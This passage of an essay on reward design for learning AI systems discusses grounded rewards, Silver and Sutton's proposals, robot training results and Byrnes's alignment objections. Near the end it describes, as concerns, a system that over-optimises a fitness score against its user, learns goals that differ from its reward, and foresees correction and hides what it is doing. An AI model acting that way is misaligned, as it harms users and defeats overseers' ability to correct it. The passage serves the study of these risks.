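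One proposed alternative is "grounded" rewards, which come from the environment. A health assistant could earn reward for changes in its user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor for its student's exam results. People can be part of the environment too. Someone who eats a cake and reports that it was tasty supplies a grounded reward, whereas an expert who reads the recipe and predicts that the cake will be good is prejudging it. Reporting how a cake tasted requires much less self-knowledge than giving a teaching demonstration.

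One of Silver and Sutton's best examples is AlphaProof, a program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written over many years. It then produced a hundred million more by working with a system that checks proofs, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The checking system can decide whether a proof is valid, but there is no such test for whether a coffee is worth waiting for.

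Robots have since made similar gains on tasks where success is clearly defined. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), researchers trained a model in simulation, rewarding it when it succeeded, and then tested it on tasks it hadn't been trained on.

| New tasks | Success before practice | Success after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks in the same simulator | 0.4% | 39.0% |
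| Picking up objects with a different, two-armed robot | 10.7% | 39.9% |
| Aligning blocks with the two-armed robot | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| 120 tasks in another simulator (after practice in two simulators) | 5.4% | 37.3% |

The first row also shows a weakness of learning from results. With a success rate of 0.4%, the original model would succeed about once in 250 attempts, so it would almost never get a reward to learn from. After learning other tasks, it succeeded at the long ones often enough to benefit from practising them, and its success rate on them rose further, to 53.2%.

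Human examples can provide a start of this kind, and they remain valuable in other ways. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) reports on a robot model that learned from 14,618 hours of robot data and succeeded in 20.0% of attempts at 20 real tasks it hadn't trained for. Adding 45,938 hours of video filmed from people's own point of view raised the success rate to 30.5%, and the number of tasks completed at least once rose from 10 to 16. With only 10 attempts at each task, the figures for single tasks are rough, but the overall trend suggests that robots still benefit from human data.

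### Somebody has to choose the measurement

In all these robot experiments, the researchers had already decided what counted as success. Success is easy to define when the task is to pick up a can, but defining it is the whole problem in the office-supplies game.

Suppose a designer rewards the robot for the number of items it makes. The robot can count them without error, but the count gives it no information about what the woman wants. The mixed batch contains 100 items and each pure batch only 90, so the robot makes the mixed batch for everyone. By counting a staple and a paperclip equally, the designer has in effect set θ to 1/2. If every θ is equally likely, the average regret is 160/9, or about 17.8, compared with 0.28 for a robot that watched an expert make just two items.

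Silver and Sutton accept that a single fixed measurement isn't enough for a system serving many users. They suggest a reward function that selects and combines measurements to suit the user's goal. If she asks to get fitter, it might combine her heart rate, sleep and step count. She would then report how satisfied she was, and the system would adjust the combination. A small amount of human data could thus guide a large amount of independent learning.

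In Hadfield-Menell's terms, all the normative information in this scheme comes from people. The measurements supply the facts, and a person's request and reports of satisfaction determine what those facts are worth. But people can report satisfaction before a problem becomes apparent. The owner who approved a house with hidden flaws would have said she was satisfied, and a person may be pleased with a fitness plan for months before it damages her knees.

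Byrnes (2025), in *The Era of Experience Has an Unsolved Technical Alignment Problem*, makes a broader objection. He imagines a system without social instincts that sees a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. It learns that people who stand in the queue get ice cream, and that Ahmed wants some. Neither fact gives it a reason to join the queue, or to care whether Ahmed gets his ice cream, unless it already values one of those outcomes. More observation would only add similar facts.

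Byrnes also doesn't think that adjusting the combination of measurements solves the problem. A powerful system that maximised a fitness score might force its user to exercise for ever. If every available combination leads to something equally bad when a system pursues it hard enough, a clever way to choose among them doesn't help. The goals a system learns can also differ from its reward. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse a highly rewarding drug because they don't want to become addicted. A system could likewise avoid a reward that its programmer had chosen carefully.

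Silver and Sutton's essay replies to a version of this worry by arguing that if a system started to turn everything into paperclips, signs of human concern could lead to a change in its reward function before it went too far. They compare this to the way people revise the goals they set for each other, and they admit that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. Byrnes agrees that this kind of correction works for today's systems and will keep working for a while. He expects it to fail once a system can plan well enough to foresee the correction and hide what it is doing.

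His claim that every combination of measurements would be disastrous is a prediction about systems far more capable than a household robot, supported by examples rather than a proof. The narrower objection applies to simple robots too. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that designers can mostly optimise only what they can measure, so they often end up with shallow measures of value. Silver and Sutton's list of possible signals includes profit, visits and likes. Like the engagement figures in his Facebook example, these don't show whether users regret their visits.
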